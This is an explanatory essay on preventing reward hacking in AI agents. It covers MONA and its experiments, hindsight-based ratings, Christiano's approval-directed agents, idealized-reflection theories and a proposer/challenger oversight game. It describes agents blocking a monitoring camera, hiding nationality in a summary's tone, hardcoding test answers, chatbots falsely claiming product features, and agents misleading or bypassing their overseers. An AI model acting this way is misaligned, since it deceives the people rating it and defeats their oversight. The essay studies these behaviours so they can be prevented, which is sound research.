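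In the third task, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The designers wanted one box in the hole, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in. The overseer was a computed forecast of how well an agent that behaved as intended would do from each position. Such an agent would never exploit a blocked camera, so blocking it earned no extra approval.

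The agent that looked only one step ahead pushed in one box, while agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the forecasts, an agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but Lindner recalled a comfortable range, roughly five to fifteen steps, in which it did the task without hacking. In another trial, MONA trained an agent that always blocked the camera to stop doing so, which shows that it can remove the hack as well as keep agents from discovering it.

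A fourth experiment was inconclusive because ordinary training did not produce a hack for MONA to prevent. Two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions, each told the most it could profitably pay. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning for a penny. The models did try signals, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 to show a high limit, and they earned more when they cooperated. But they went back to competing, as they also did under MONA.

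*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) appears to be the only published replication attempt. Heath used DeepMind's released data on neural-network agents to calculate that, by the end of ordinary training, agents hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%, compared with 0% and 99.9% for MONA. This checks the published result but does not repeat the training.

Heath also replaced the perfect overseer with two simple classifiers. One estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour, the other estimated how likely it was to be part of a hack, and approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Its training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath points out that an agent that rarely finishes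 anything has little chance to hack, so the absence of hacking is almost no evidence about whether an imperfect overseer is safe.

### Hacks that fit inside one step

MONA does not address single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could write good tests and then write code that listed the expected answers instead of solving the problem. The model sometimes did this under both methods, and the penalty for long code was partly meant to discourage it.

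Lindner told Filan that ordinary training on human ratings of single chatbot replies is already roughly MONA. Such training can still reward flattery, as the GPT-4o episode showed, because a flattering reply gets its thumbs-up in one step.

An assistant can also tamper within a single step, as the myopic agents in REALab did. To avoid rewarding this, developers would have to collect the forecast before the assistant acts, or rate a separately drawn action, as in decoupled approval.

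Influence by history can also continue. If the assistant happens to draw up a thin checklist, training on the second step rewards a return that satisfies it. The assistant isn't rewarded for having made the checklist thin, but it still learns to exploit thin checklists.

A misleading description, such as the "flexible saver fare", directly distorts the overseer's forecast. *MONA* acknowledges that an agent has an incentive to make the overseer believe that an action will turn out well. The paper would let the agent explain its action before the rating, which helps an overseer who has missed a good reason for the action, but it warns that this makes single-step hacking more likely.

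The paper recommends making steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the model could not do catastrophic or irreversible harm, because longer steps let it find better strategies. He suggests reviewing an agent's approach to a research problem after an hour instead of waiting for the result of a day's work. For a very capable agent, the longest safe step might be too short for the agent to do much, and nobody knows how to calculate its length.

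### When the overseer's forecast is wrong

An overseer can misjudge where a step leads. Filan put to Lindner an objection that AI researcher Richard Ngo raised in 2020. Suppose an AI system is writing a book and asks for a rating of the first paragraph. The overseer imagines the finished book, expects it to sell well and approves, without realizing that it will be propaganda. Training on that single rating then rewards the first step of a long plan to mislead readers.

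Lindner agreed that such a plan could earn the highest approval. But he replied that training improves a model through small changes, so it is unlikely to reach a plan whose early steps bring no advantage until the whole plan is in place. In response, Filan gave the example of a system that designs chemicals. One batch happens to make the overseer slightly woozy and cheerful. The overseer foresees giving later batches a thumbs-up and therefore approves of this one, so each small move toward a stronger drug earns a higher rating. Lindner did not object to the logic and questioned only how often such cases would arise.

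The overseer in this example is forecasting their own later rating. The same mistake would undo MONA's protection for the owner whose assistant might get them hooked on games. If the owner asks "Will I be glad of this later?", they should expect to be very glad, because by then they would be hooked. MONA needs the owner to ask whether the games serve what they want now, which would produce a low forecast, but nothing in the training procedure ensures that overseers forecast this way.

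Filan suggested that the danger is greatest when the overseer knows a moderate amount. An overseer who cannot see how a step would produce a high reward gives it no special approval. One who foresees both the reward and the dishonest way of getting it will object. The danger arises when the overseer correctly foresees the reward but not the method. For example, an assistant might propose hiring an agency to reduce its owner's tax bill. The owner rightly expects a smaller bill and approves, but can't foresee that the agency will leave out some income. Lindner thinks this middle case is rare, but he has no general method for keeping it out of the ratings.

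We can infer little about this from the robustness to errors in Camera Dropbox. Random errors favour no particular strategy, and Lindner expects them to do little harm because dangerous strategies are hard to find by chance. A consistent tendency to overrate certain first steps would be more worrying, but the experiments did not include one.

### Good steps that the overseer cannot recognize

MONA also gives up good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. *MONA* proves that this need not limit the agent to the overseer's skill. Suppose the forecast f gives the total later reward that a particular expert would earn by taking over after the agent's step. An agent that perfectly maximizes r + f then does at least as well as the expert from every situation, because at each step it chooses the best action given that the expert would take over afterward. If f instead gives the reward that the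 best possible player would earn, the agent plays perfectly.

Real overseers fall between these cases. One example in the paper is move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. According to the paper, it would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn under MONA, because a human overseer would not have foreseen its value.

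Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this too pessimistic. Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, even though they would not have played it. Some opening moves that Go programs introduced looked bad to people until they had played about ten moves further. Lindner agreed that experts who debated such a move might come to approve of it. The size of the loss is currently a matter of opinion, and Filan proposed to measure it by training a Go program on the forecasts of a system that plays like a good amateur and seeing how far the program surpassed its overseer.

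Lindner is optimistic because he often recognizes a student's research proposal as excellent even though he would not have thought of it. He therefore expects an agent that learns from his ratings to become a better researcher than he is. He hopes it would be good enough for work such as automating alignment research, though he does not claim it would match what ordinary training could achieve with a reliable reward. His argument depends on ideas being much easier to judge than to invent, and the difference in difficulty probably varies greatly between fields.

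The paper advises against using MONA on current systems, arguing that people can still find and correct most reward hacks before they do serious harm. It makes an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and do not trust a monitor to catch them.

### Letting results back into the rating

An overseer who cannot tell whether a step is good may want to try it and see what happens. The DeepMind researchers tested a version of this on the loan task. They gave the summary to a fixed copy of Gemini, let the copy make the loan decision, and used the reward for that decision as approval for the summary, in place of an overseer's judgment. Training still gave the summary no credit for the agent's own later decision.

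The hack returned when the agent learned to convey nationality through tone, and the fixed copy responded to the tone without being trained to. The agent could exploit the predictable reactions of the model that finished the task, even though it could not coordinate with its later self.

The paper ranks six ways of producing a forecast, from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer rates a step | Hacks that can still earn approval |
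|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help them finish the task themselves | Those the overseer would mistake for progress in their own plan |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Those whose first step looks useful to the overseer |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Those the predictor foresees but the overseer does not |
| Finishes the task in a simulation or in reality and counts the reward | Those the overseer completes without realizing it |
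| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | Any that work in the simulation |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | The same as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

The researchers expect the second way to be the best choice in many cases. The first is too restrictive because the overseer would have to be able to complete the whole plan. In the third, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve without knowing why the price had risen. So far, only the loan experiment supports this ranking. Heath's short runs were too weak to test it.

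Past results can also influence an overseer's approval. In a discussion about designing rewards, Christiano accepted that an overseer will sometimes expect a step to go well because similar steps have gone well before. He considered this reasoning too important to leave out, but conceded that it brings back the risks of rating by results, even when nobody rates the approval-directed agent with hindsight.

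A critic in that discussion gave the example of someone defending a computer network with an imperfect attack detector. They try many defences, and one happens to make the detector miss real attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine defences each cut both real and reported attacks from 20 a month to 15, while a tenth leaves real attacks at 20 but cuts reported attacks to 2. An overseer who relies on the record will give the tenth defence the highest forecast the next time the agent proposes it.

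No single rating here breaks MONA's rule. The agent earned nothing extra the first time, because the overseer gave the rating before seeing any result. It earns the credit later, after the overseer has learned from the false record. This feedback is slower than in ordinary training and affects only steps that resemble earlier ones, but it favours the same defence.

The critic added that people who make their own decisions can be fooled in the same way. Christiano had argued that an overseer who makes sophisticated decisions understands why they work, but the critic doubted that someone who relies on past success could understand this. The critic seems right. An overseer who counted only the successes they could explain would reject many useful steps, just as doctors would lose useful drugs if they prescribed only those whose workings they understood. A less restrictive rule would be to trust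 a record only if the agent could not have affected the measurements. For the network, the overseer might check the detector against an independent log of intrusions.

Learned overseers have the same weakness. Heath's classifiers learned from examples whose labels distinguished hacks from intended behaviour. In practice, a developer would label an undetected hack as a success, and the classifier would learn to approve the steps that led to it.

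### Rating after simulated hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recommend the opposite remedy, asking for a rating only after the rater has seen what happened. They argue that ordinary human ratings already contain a forecast of the outcome, which a chatbot can distort. A shopper who has just been told that a television has everything they want will rate the conversation highly, because they have not yet taken it home and found out whether that is true.

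The argument compares two averages. Let s be the true state of the world, z the shopper's state of mind after the conversation, and U(s, z) the benefit the shopper can expect if they act on z in that world. A rating at the end of the conversation reflects

Σ b(s | z) U(s, z),

where b(s | z) is the probability that the shopper now gives to s. A rating with simulated hindsight reflects

Σ P(s) U(s, z),

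where P comes from an AI model of the world that has not seen the conversation. The chatbot can raise the first average by making the shopper believe in a better world. It has no influence over P, so it can raise the second only by leading the shopper to a better decision. If the world model is wrong, training may still reward bad advice, but the chatbot cannot cause those errors.

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, only the chatbot could see the features of the three products. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and rated the service. A purchase that failed the customer's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a $400 product would have done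 scored 0.8.

When a small Llama model was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the true benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three did. When the model was trained with simulated hindsight instead, satisfaction and benefit rose together, and the chatbot said that no product met the requirement. Liang and colleagues report that people in an online study made better choices and were more satisfied when they used the chatbots trained on hindsight.

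*MONA* replies that this work addresses a single-step hack, in which the chatbot says something pleasing but false. *MONA* focuses on hacks that take several steps, where showing the overseer an outcome can bring the hack back, as it did on the loan task. It argues that for future systems with superhuman abilities, it will be safer to keep ratings based on foresight and deal with single-step hacks by giving the overseer more help.

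Both positions make sense for the cases their authors had in mind. The assistant's ticket and checklist show the difference, again with invented ratings.

| Step | Rating by foresight | Rating after simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable ticket, honest label | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Same ticket, labelled "flexible saver fare" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Full checklist | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Thin checklist | 0.6 | 1.0 |

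Foresight rewards the misleading label. A simulation in which the owner tries to cancel and loses the fare corrects this, because the assistant can't change the airline's terms. Hindsight gives the wrong answer for the checklist, because the outcome is a perfect score that the assistant made easy to reach.

Simulated hindsight is therefore safer when the simulation will reveal anything the agent might mislead the overseer about and the agent cannot affect how the outcome looks. Purchases and bookings often meet both conditions. Foresight is safer when the agent helps produce the evidence of its own success, as when it writes its own tests, or when a plan could succeed in ways the overseer would not understand.

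Extending the simulation can move a case from one group to the other. If it continued until a tax inspector examined the return, the thin checklist would lose its advantage. But the developers would have to know in advance that the simulation needed an inspection, and MONA is for cases in which they do not know what to look for. Foresight can also miss problems, as with the misleading label. A step that both misleads the overseer and makes its results look good would earn a high rating either way.

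## Approval from an overseer who reflects at length

Withholding, decoupling and rating by foresight do not correct the mistake of an owner who gives 0.9 to a polished but faulty tax return. They limit how the assistant can influence the rating, but the owner still bases it on a brief look. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* presents Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal, in which the agent estimates the rating its overseer would give each available action after considering it at length. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate.

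If I(s, a) is that rating for action a in situation s, the agent chooses the action that maximizes

E[I(s, a)],

where the expectation covers the agent's uncertainty about what the overseer would conclude. Nobody has to do the considering. Christiano imagines the overseer relaxing on a beach while many agents act on predictions of what he would think.

Because the deliberation is imaginary, it can be very long. Christiano concedes that the agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so the less able of the two limits the quality of the decisions. But a hypothetical overseer can think for hours about each of the billions of small decisions an agent makes in a second. In chess, the overseer could rate each choice of which line of play to examine next, and many good choices might lead to a better move than the overseer would ever have found. The imaginary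 overseer can also have powerful computers, a staff of assistants or the benefit of hindsight.

However, the more the imagined overseer knows that the agent doesn't, the more carefully it has to rate actions. In Christiano's example, an agent thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses. The overseer could instead judge what was best given the agent's knowledge, or let the ratings reflect how bad each outcome is. For example, if a safe crossing gets 1, a collapse gets 0 and an unnecessary detour gets 0.995, the detour has the higher expected rating.

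### Three ways to specify the rating

The developers have to specify which rating the agent should predict. This is easiest if the agent understands ordinary language and can assign probabilities to sentences. For each action, they ask the agent what score from 0 to 1 the owner would give that action with an understanding of the situation and a few hours to decide. To get a wiser overseer, they change the question. This was hypothetical in 2014. A developer could now ask a chatbot this question, but checking the answer would still require giving the owner those few hours.

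An agent at the opposite extreme can assign probabilities only to exact mathematical statements, such as "algorithm A returns y on input x", so the developers must define the reflecting overseer in mathematics. Christiano (2012) had already attempted something similar in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying an AI system's values by describing how to find out what is good. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of referring to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good the writer would judge it after an idealized process of reflection.

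The 2012 definition combines a mathematical model of one human brain with an imaginary environment in which that brain has a computer with unlimited power. The person can reflect for centuries, and the AI system's goal is whatever the person outputs at the end. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to defining a number as the count of primes below 2^(2^100). The definition is exact, although nobody can compute the answer, and the hope is that an AI system could at least estimate it.

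A reader of Christiano's *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the post that introduced the idea to the forum LessWrong, doubted that an AI system could work out what the person in the definition would think. Suppose the developers replace the definition's brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the scans. We could still say that the person would probably condemn torture, but an AI system with only the formal definition could not reach that conclusion. Christiano argued that the system could learn from people's understanding of one another, or ask them. The reader replied that asking would not help unless somebody could first explain formally what "torture" meant. Christiano did not regard the 2012 definition as an adequate solution, and in 2014 he was still hesitant about such definitions. He expected real systems to share some human concepts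 but not all.

The remaining way is to learn from examples, which Christiano considered harder. At each time T, the agent has a probabilistic model of approval_T(a), the rating of each possible action a. It takes the action with the highest expected rating and then records a new observation. The overseer may enter a rating for any action at any past time, and the agent updates its model. Christiano later added a note to the essay that systems trained by gradient descent most resemble this case, so it probably matters most in practice.

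This version again allows some ways to influence the ratings. A clever agent learns that approval_T(a) is whatever rating someone eventually enters. Christiano argues that the agent won't try to manipulate the entry, because it only predicts what the overseer will say. But he notes that the prediction depends on what the agent expects itself to do, and that someone other than the overseer might enter the ratings. In what he calls the most pathological case, the intruder gains access because the agent's behaviour changed.

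A calculation with invented figures shows how such a belief could sustain itself. Suppose the assistant assigns probability q to handing a thief its owner's password, in which case the thief will enter a rating of 1 for that and 0 for everything else. Otherwise the owner will enter 0 for handing it over and 0.8 for honest work. The expected ratings are q for helping the thief and 0.8(1 − q) for honest work, so helping the thief has the higher expected rating if q is above 4/9. An assistant that starts with a lower q does honest work and has no reason to change, while one that starts with a higher q helps the thief and so makes its expectation come true.

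Christiano also mentioned stranger ways the rater could be replaced. An agent might come to believe it lives in a simulation whose operator chooses the ratings. Or the simplest explanation of the ratings so far might be a program that imitates the overseer to gain influence later. He thought most attempts to specify the overseer would fail harmlessly, since a botched description of one person is unlikely to pick out another equally intelligent person. He was more worried about learning from examples, and would not have wanted to use it where the stakes were high.

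### Why rate actions instead of outcomes

The 2012 definition gives the AI system a goal to pursue. Readers worried that such a system might gather resources before working out what the goal required, because resources are useful for almost any goal. One called it an "eventually-Friendly AI" and feared that the destructive early phase might never end. An approval-directed agent that doesn't know what its overseer would say has the easier option of asking, as long as it knows that the overseer would approve of that. Christiano thinks that even a weak reasoner could learn general rules, such as that people tend to disapprove of actions that take control away from them.

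Christiano also argues that if an apathetic overseer rates proposals superficially, the agent becomes half-hearted and somebody soon notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the problem, because people who found it would change the goal. This argument is persuasive for an overseer who is merely lazy, because an owner who gives every tax return 0.5 would get an aimless assistant. But errors that favour something in particular are more dangerous. Christiano makes an exception for an overseer who deliberately approves of actions that conceal the mistake, though an overseer can also do this unintentionally. The owner approves of the polished return because its missing income is hard to see.

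Rating actions also avoids making design decisions permanent. A system built to pursue a goal might never correct a bad decision theory, poor starting assumptions or, in one of Christiano's examples, a bad attitude towards infinity. An approval-directed agent will change any of these if its overseer would approve, and it will look for flaws if the overseer wants it to. It can even replace the overseer. A persuasive outsider could exploit this by talking the real owner into naming a new overseer, so it is safer to require approval from an overseer who has thought about the change for longer.

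The overseer can also improve gradually. Judging an assistant's next action takes far less knowledge than judging outcomes directly, which requires being able to evaluate, at least in principle, the whole future of the universe. An overseer who judges actions can become more capable along with the assistant. Christiano expects this process to end well if early overseers approve of more powerful successors and can recognize which changes are improvements. Both conditions are hard to meet, especially if the successor reasons in ways the earlier overseer can't follow.

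### What an imaginary judge is protected from

In the four-action example, honest work has a reflective rating of 0.8 and polished but faulty work has 0.3, so honest error shrinks. Tampering stays at 0 because editing the survey form does not change what the owner would have concluded in an imaginary study.

Bribes, fatigue and habit can't influence the imaginary judge either, provided that the definition specifies which version of the owner the reflection starts from. If it starts from the owner as they are today, and the assistant has already got them hooked on games, the judge begins as a person who craves games. Starting from the owner as they were on the day they installed the assistant would remove that influence, but would also leave out everything the owner has sensibly learned since. A reader raised a similar worry about the 2012 definition, which starts from one scanned brain and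 might become outdated as people changed. The reply was that the person in the environment could use the computer to simulate later kinds of people. The reader pointed out that these simulations would never run, so the AI system would have to guess their results.

In the same discussion, another reader asked whether an AI system could influence the imaginary person without any physical contact. Someone reflecting on what the system should do might predict how it would respond to different instructions. The system could then benefit from being one for which an easy goal looked like the best choice. One answer was to have the imaginary person produce the goal without receiving any information from the system. But Christiano had suggested that the simulated people might watch the system's reasoning when deciding what to reward. That would be useful, but it would also give the system a way to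 influence them again.

A judge who only has to define a goal can be isolated from outside influence. A judge of particular actions has to receive a description of each one, and the agent or its builder can influence the judgment by choosing what the description contains. An imaginary owner who has all afternoon is more likely to ask what "flexible saver fare" means, but could also spend the afternoon reading a very persuasive argument. If no real person read that argument, the harm would come from the action that the imaginary owner approved.

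### Predicting a rating that nobody has given

The agent never observes an ideal rating, so it has to estimate one, usually from ratings that real people gave in a hurry. Suppose its estimate is a mixture with weight w on the quick rating and 1 − w on the reflective one. The predicted ratings are

honest work: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.7w = 0.8 − 0.1w

polished but faulty work: 0.3(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.3 + 0.6w

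Polished work wins when 0.3 + 0.6w > 0.8 − 0.1w. Collecting terms gives 0.7w > 0.5, so w must be above 5/7, or about 0.71.

| Weight on quick ratings | Honest work | Polished but faulty work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 5/7 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The threshold for w is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 5/7, because the owner prefers honest work by 0.5 on reflection and polished work by 0.2 at a glance. If the flaw were less serious and reflection lowered the return on polished work only to 0.7, the preference for honest work on reflection would be just 0.1, and polished work would win once w passed 1/3. Idealization can therefore work with a less accurate predictor when the hidden flaw is more serious.

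A threshold of 5/7 is less generous than it looks, because it applies to only one faulty return and an agent might choose among thousands. With w at 0.5, honest work has a predicted rating of 0.75. A return that would get 1 at a glance needs a reflective rating only slightly above 0.5 to beat that, so the agent would choose a return that its owner would, on reflection, rate well below honest work.

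Tampering can return in the same way if people gave the quick ratings after the assistant had acted. The recorded rating for tampering is then 5.1 instead of 0.1, and its predicted rating is 5.1w, which exceeds 0.8 − 0.1w once w passes 2/13, or about 0.15. Learning to predict an incorruptible judge from corrupted ratings can thus undo the protection at a much lower weight than learning from honestly mistaken ones. Withholding or decoupling would remove tampering's advantage.

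Developers could also collect some careful ratings. If the predictor can't distinguish careful ratings from quick ones and learns their average, w is the share of quick ratings, so more than two in seven ratings would have to be careful to keep honest work ahead. It would take less effort to label each rating with the time the rater spent and have the agent predict the rating of someone who spent a long time. Counterfactual oversight suits this because it needs so few reviews that each can take hours. The agent could then learn what people conclude after an afternoon of reflection, but not what they would conclude after a century of it.

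The trend from shorter to longer reflection may not predict what the owner would approve of after much longer reflection. The owner might rate the polished return 0.9 after one minute, ten minutes and an hour, then notice the missing income and drop the rating to 0.3. The earlier ratings would have given no sign of the drop. To foresee it, the agent would have to know about the omission and understand that the owner would object. It would then be relying on its knowledge of tax and of its owner, and nobody could check its prediction against an actual century of reflection.

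### Consulting one's own future answers

*Implementing our considered judgment* tries to extend reflection far beyond the time anyone really spends on it. A person has a few days to answer a question Q and may consult an oracle, J, as often as they like. If R[Q, J] is the answer they finally write down, J represents their considered judgement when

J(Q) = R[Q, J]

for every question. Further reflection with J's help then leaves J's answers unchanged. A theorem about fixed points guarantees that at least one such J exists, if its answers may be random.

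To decide whether White can force a win in a chess position, for example, the person asks the oracle about the position after each legal move. The answers depend on further questions about later positions, until the game is over and the person can see who has won. No one in this chain has to think for more than a few days, but the final answer could be perfect. Similarly, the owner of the tax return could ask about each source of income separately and get answers that each reflect days of thought.

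A powerful predictor can stand in for J, with random reviews as in counterfactual oversight. In one case out of a hundred, chosen at random, the person spends the few days and adds the real answer to the record. Each session is short enough to take place, unlike a century of reflection. If the predictor is perfect, its answers satisfy the equation.

In the simplest version, the training questions are random strings, perhaps 99.999% of them gibberish, so an imperfect predictor could get every meaningful question wrong and still look almost perfectly accurate. The person might also behave oddly, because someone who flipped 100,000 coins and found that they spelled out a sensible question about scientific method would suspect a trick. The post proposes having the predictor generate training questions by predicting which questions people will ask while answering others, so that it trains on the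 kind of question it will have to answer.

Even a perfect predictor could settle on a bad answer. Suppose a text V is so persuasive that anyone who reads it from the oracle gives V as their own answer. An oracle that answers V to every question then satisfies the equation. The post calls this extreme case unlikely, because people can answer some questions without help and check their reasoning in great detail. It gives more weight to the possibility that a harmful answer spreads partway through a network of related questions. Checking helps only if it removes errors faster than it introduces them.

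The person also needs some minimum ability. A four-year-old with such an oracle would still play terrible chess, because they wouldn't know what to ask. The post suggests that an adult with a few days probably has enough ability, because they know to ask how to approach a question. It offers no proof of this, and a wiser version of us might think that adults don't know what to ask either.

### Whether reflection would preserve the overseer's values

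The calculations so far have assumed that the reflective rating is the right one. Christiano himself raised the concern that a person's priorities might change if they thought for a very long time or discovered that they were inside a thought experiment. They might care less about the real world or decide that they live in a simulation.

One reader of *Formalizing value extrapolation* asked how it would feel to be locked in a box for life to decide whether to cure a man's cancer. The reader suggested that a person in that position might become mentally ill after ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would start by creating pleasant surroundings and some company. But he conceded that if he found himself in an obviously hypothetical situation, he would change his views about how much people in such situations matter.

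Comfortable surroundings create other problems. A person with complete control of their world could enjoy its pleasures forever and keep putting off the question. They would also have to keep their values steady while building a whole society, which another reader thought far too hard for one person. Early choices about the surroundings could shape everything that followed. If part of what people value is their own welfare, the imaginary people might also define the AI system's goal to benefit themselves instead of the people outside.

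*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects to handing the problem to simulated people at all. It suggests that researchers instead study how humans make decisions, idealize that procedure by the procedure's own criteria, and give the result to an AI system. This would avoid the boredom and the spite, but researchers would still have to work out what the criteria are and what to do when they conflict.

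### Ideal advisers and their critics

Moral philosophers have debated a similar idea for decades. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains its appeal with simple cases. A thirsty man no longer wants the liquid in a glass once he learns that it is poison, and this change seems to be progress. Full-information theories generalize from such cases. In Norlin's (1995) summary, a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, intellectually and imaginatively, her situation and the lives open to her. This fully informed self is her "Ideal Advisor". In Peter Railton's (1986) version, the adviser also makes no errors in reasoning and considers what her actual, less informed self should want.

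The adviser has to understand lives that would have made her a different person. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks how someone could choose between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business, when each choice would change what she loved and hated. David Sobel raised a related problem in 1994. Some lives feel the way they do partly because the person living them knows no alternative, so an adviser who knows all the alternatives can't experience them from the inside.

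Rosati also questions why the adviser's opinion should have authority over the actual person. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati argues that these theories identify a person with her current motives, although her ideals may conflict with them. For example, a man who envies his colleagues might want to become someone who doesn't. Beaulieu replies that a theory can count such ideals among a person's motives. The adviser would then start with both the man's envy and his ideal, and the theory would still need a way to decide between them.

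Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of indirect normativity, would have an AI system act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, to the extent that those wishes agreed. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines theories on which something is valuable to a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. Carlsmith, a philosopher, has been inclined to accept such a theory, but he doubts that it can supply a single authoritative standard.

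One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. You are an altruist, and you know the book would convert you. Your ideal self is an egoist who regards the book as a revelation if ideal reflection includes reading it, and an altruist who regards it as brainwashing if not. Appealing to the truth can't settle which of them is right, because on these theories the outcome of reflection is what makes something valuable.

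Carlsmith considers three sources for the rules of reflection. One is the facts alone, which might be enough if, for example, the rules simply require full information. Full information would correct mistakes like loving a puppy without knowing that it is an unfeeling robot. But people who know all the facts may still not know how to settle conflicts between their values, and people who learn the same facts in a different order may reach different verdicts. A being with full information might also need a galaxy-sized brain and want a world that we could neither understand nor see the point of.

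The rules for reflection might instead come from the person's present attitudes, as when Yudkowsky refers to the people we wish we were. But people are often torn about how to reflect, and this approach puts their current opinions about it beyond criticism. The rules might also be those an ideal self would endorse, but this is circular and too easy to satisfy. A person brainwashed into valuing only paperclips might well endorse the brainwashing. Adding more checks does not end the difficulty, because if ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, one can always ask why there aren't a hundred copies.

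These problems would matter less if every reasonable way of reflecting led to the same conclusions, but whether it would is an open question. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) reconsiders whether reason can criticize what people desire for its own sake. He rejects the answer he gave thirty years earlier but thinks the nature of agency offers a more promising one. Carlsmith suggests that partial agreement may often be enough. For example, hardly any idealized version of you would want to eat as many bricks as possible, even if the versions disagreed about much else. He thinks people ultimately have to choose which of their possible selves to listen to.

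For the tax return, partial agreement is probably enough, because an ordinary owner will object to omitted income whatever they read first. A legal but aggressive way of avoiding tax would be harder. Suppose the owner would rate it 0.9 after first reading about property rights and 0.4 after first reading about public services, while a plain return gets 0.8 either way. The assistant should then use the scheme only if reflection is defined as starting with property rights. If it averaged the two ratings, it would prefer the plain return, 0.8 to 0.65, but someone would still have to choose the averaging rule and the reading lists. If the definition left the order open, the assistant could favour whichever order justified what it was already likely to do.

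### A few hours at a desk

In reply, Christiano suggests a much shorter reflection, using what the overseer would say after "a few hours of sitting at my desk under completely normal conditions". The overseer would have little time to pursue unexpected lines of thought and would stay close to their usual beliefs and values. Developers could actually run such sessions, which would let them collect examples and measure the agent's errors.

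The modest version also has support in philosophy. In *Constructivism and Wise Judgment*, Tiberius treats correct judgements about what we have reason to do as the result of a process we can follow ourselves. Carlsmith sometimes imagines consulting a "ghost" version of himself that can see anything in space and time but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts the ghost more because of its limits. The more he imagines it becoming a civilization with technology and altered minds, the less sure he is that its values are still his own.

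An overseer who reflects only briefly finds fewer faults, but may still find enough to favor honest work. Suppose that after an afternoon's reflection the owner rates honest work 0.8, and rates the polished return 0.3 if they have noticed the omission and 0.9 if they haven't. If they notice it with probability f, the polished return has an expected rating of 0.9 − 0.6f, so honest work has the higher expected rating when f is above 1/6. But an agent that searches among many returns may find one whose omission takes a week to discover, and for that return f is close to zero.

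The owner at the desk will also keep most of their prejudices. A person who has never questioned how they treat a relative is unlikely to start during an afternoon of rating an assistant's letters. Long reflection was meant to correct such attitudes, and the short version is safer partly because it leaves them unchanged. Someone must still choose the conditions, such as whether the owner is rested and can phone an accountant, but these choices are easier to understand than the design of an imaginary civilization.

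The greatest loss is in what the agent can do. If the overseer can't see within a few hours why a plan is good, the agent won't choose it unless the agent expects a high rating anyway. To address this, Christiano proposes making the overseer more capable in small steps. In Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, an overseer who thinks for a long time can supervise an agent slightly smarter than themselves, and that agent can help supervise the next. Small steps are easier to predict than a leap to centuries of reflection. But each overseer approves the next using its current values, so a shift in values that one overseer overlooks becomes part of the standard for all later ones.

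## Overseers helped by AI, and descriptions that persuade them

An owner with only an afternoon may miss an omission that takes a week to find, but another AI system might find it in seconds and show the owner where to look. Such help is the practical substitute for long reflection, which nobody has time for. Christiano included it in his Arbital post *Concrete approval-directed agents*, where a second learner may challenge a proposal before the system acts on it.

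### A proposer, a challenger and their payoffs

One learner, A, proposes actions, and another, B, may challenge them. B examines 1% of the proposals and gets a reward of 0 for each one it lets pass. When B challenges a proposal, the human operator uses as many AI assistants as she needs to find and weigh possible faults. She then gives A a reward of +1 if the proposal was good or −1 if it was bad, and gives B +1 if the challenge was appropriate or −1 if not.

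The assistants follow the same procedure, except that B examines everything they propose. B can therefore also challenge an assistant that tries to mislead the operator, and the operator can start more assistants to help her judge that dispute.

If the operator will uphold a challenge with probability p, B's expected payoff from making it is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

The reward for silence is 0, so B should challenge only when p is above one half. This spares the operator many weak complaints, but p is a forecast of her verdict, and her verdict may be wrong. Suppose B notices the missing income in the polished tax return but sees only a 40% chance of convincing the owner. The average reward for a challenge would be −0.2, so B stays silent and the faulty return goes out. B would also expect a positive reward for a false accusation if the owner was more likely than not to believe it.

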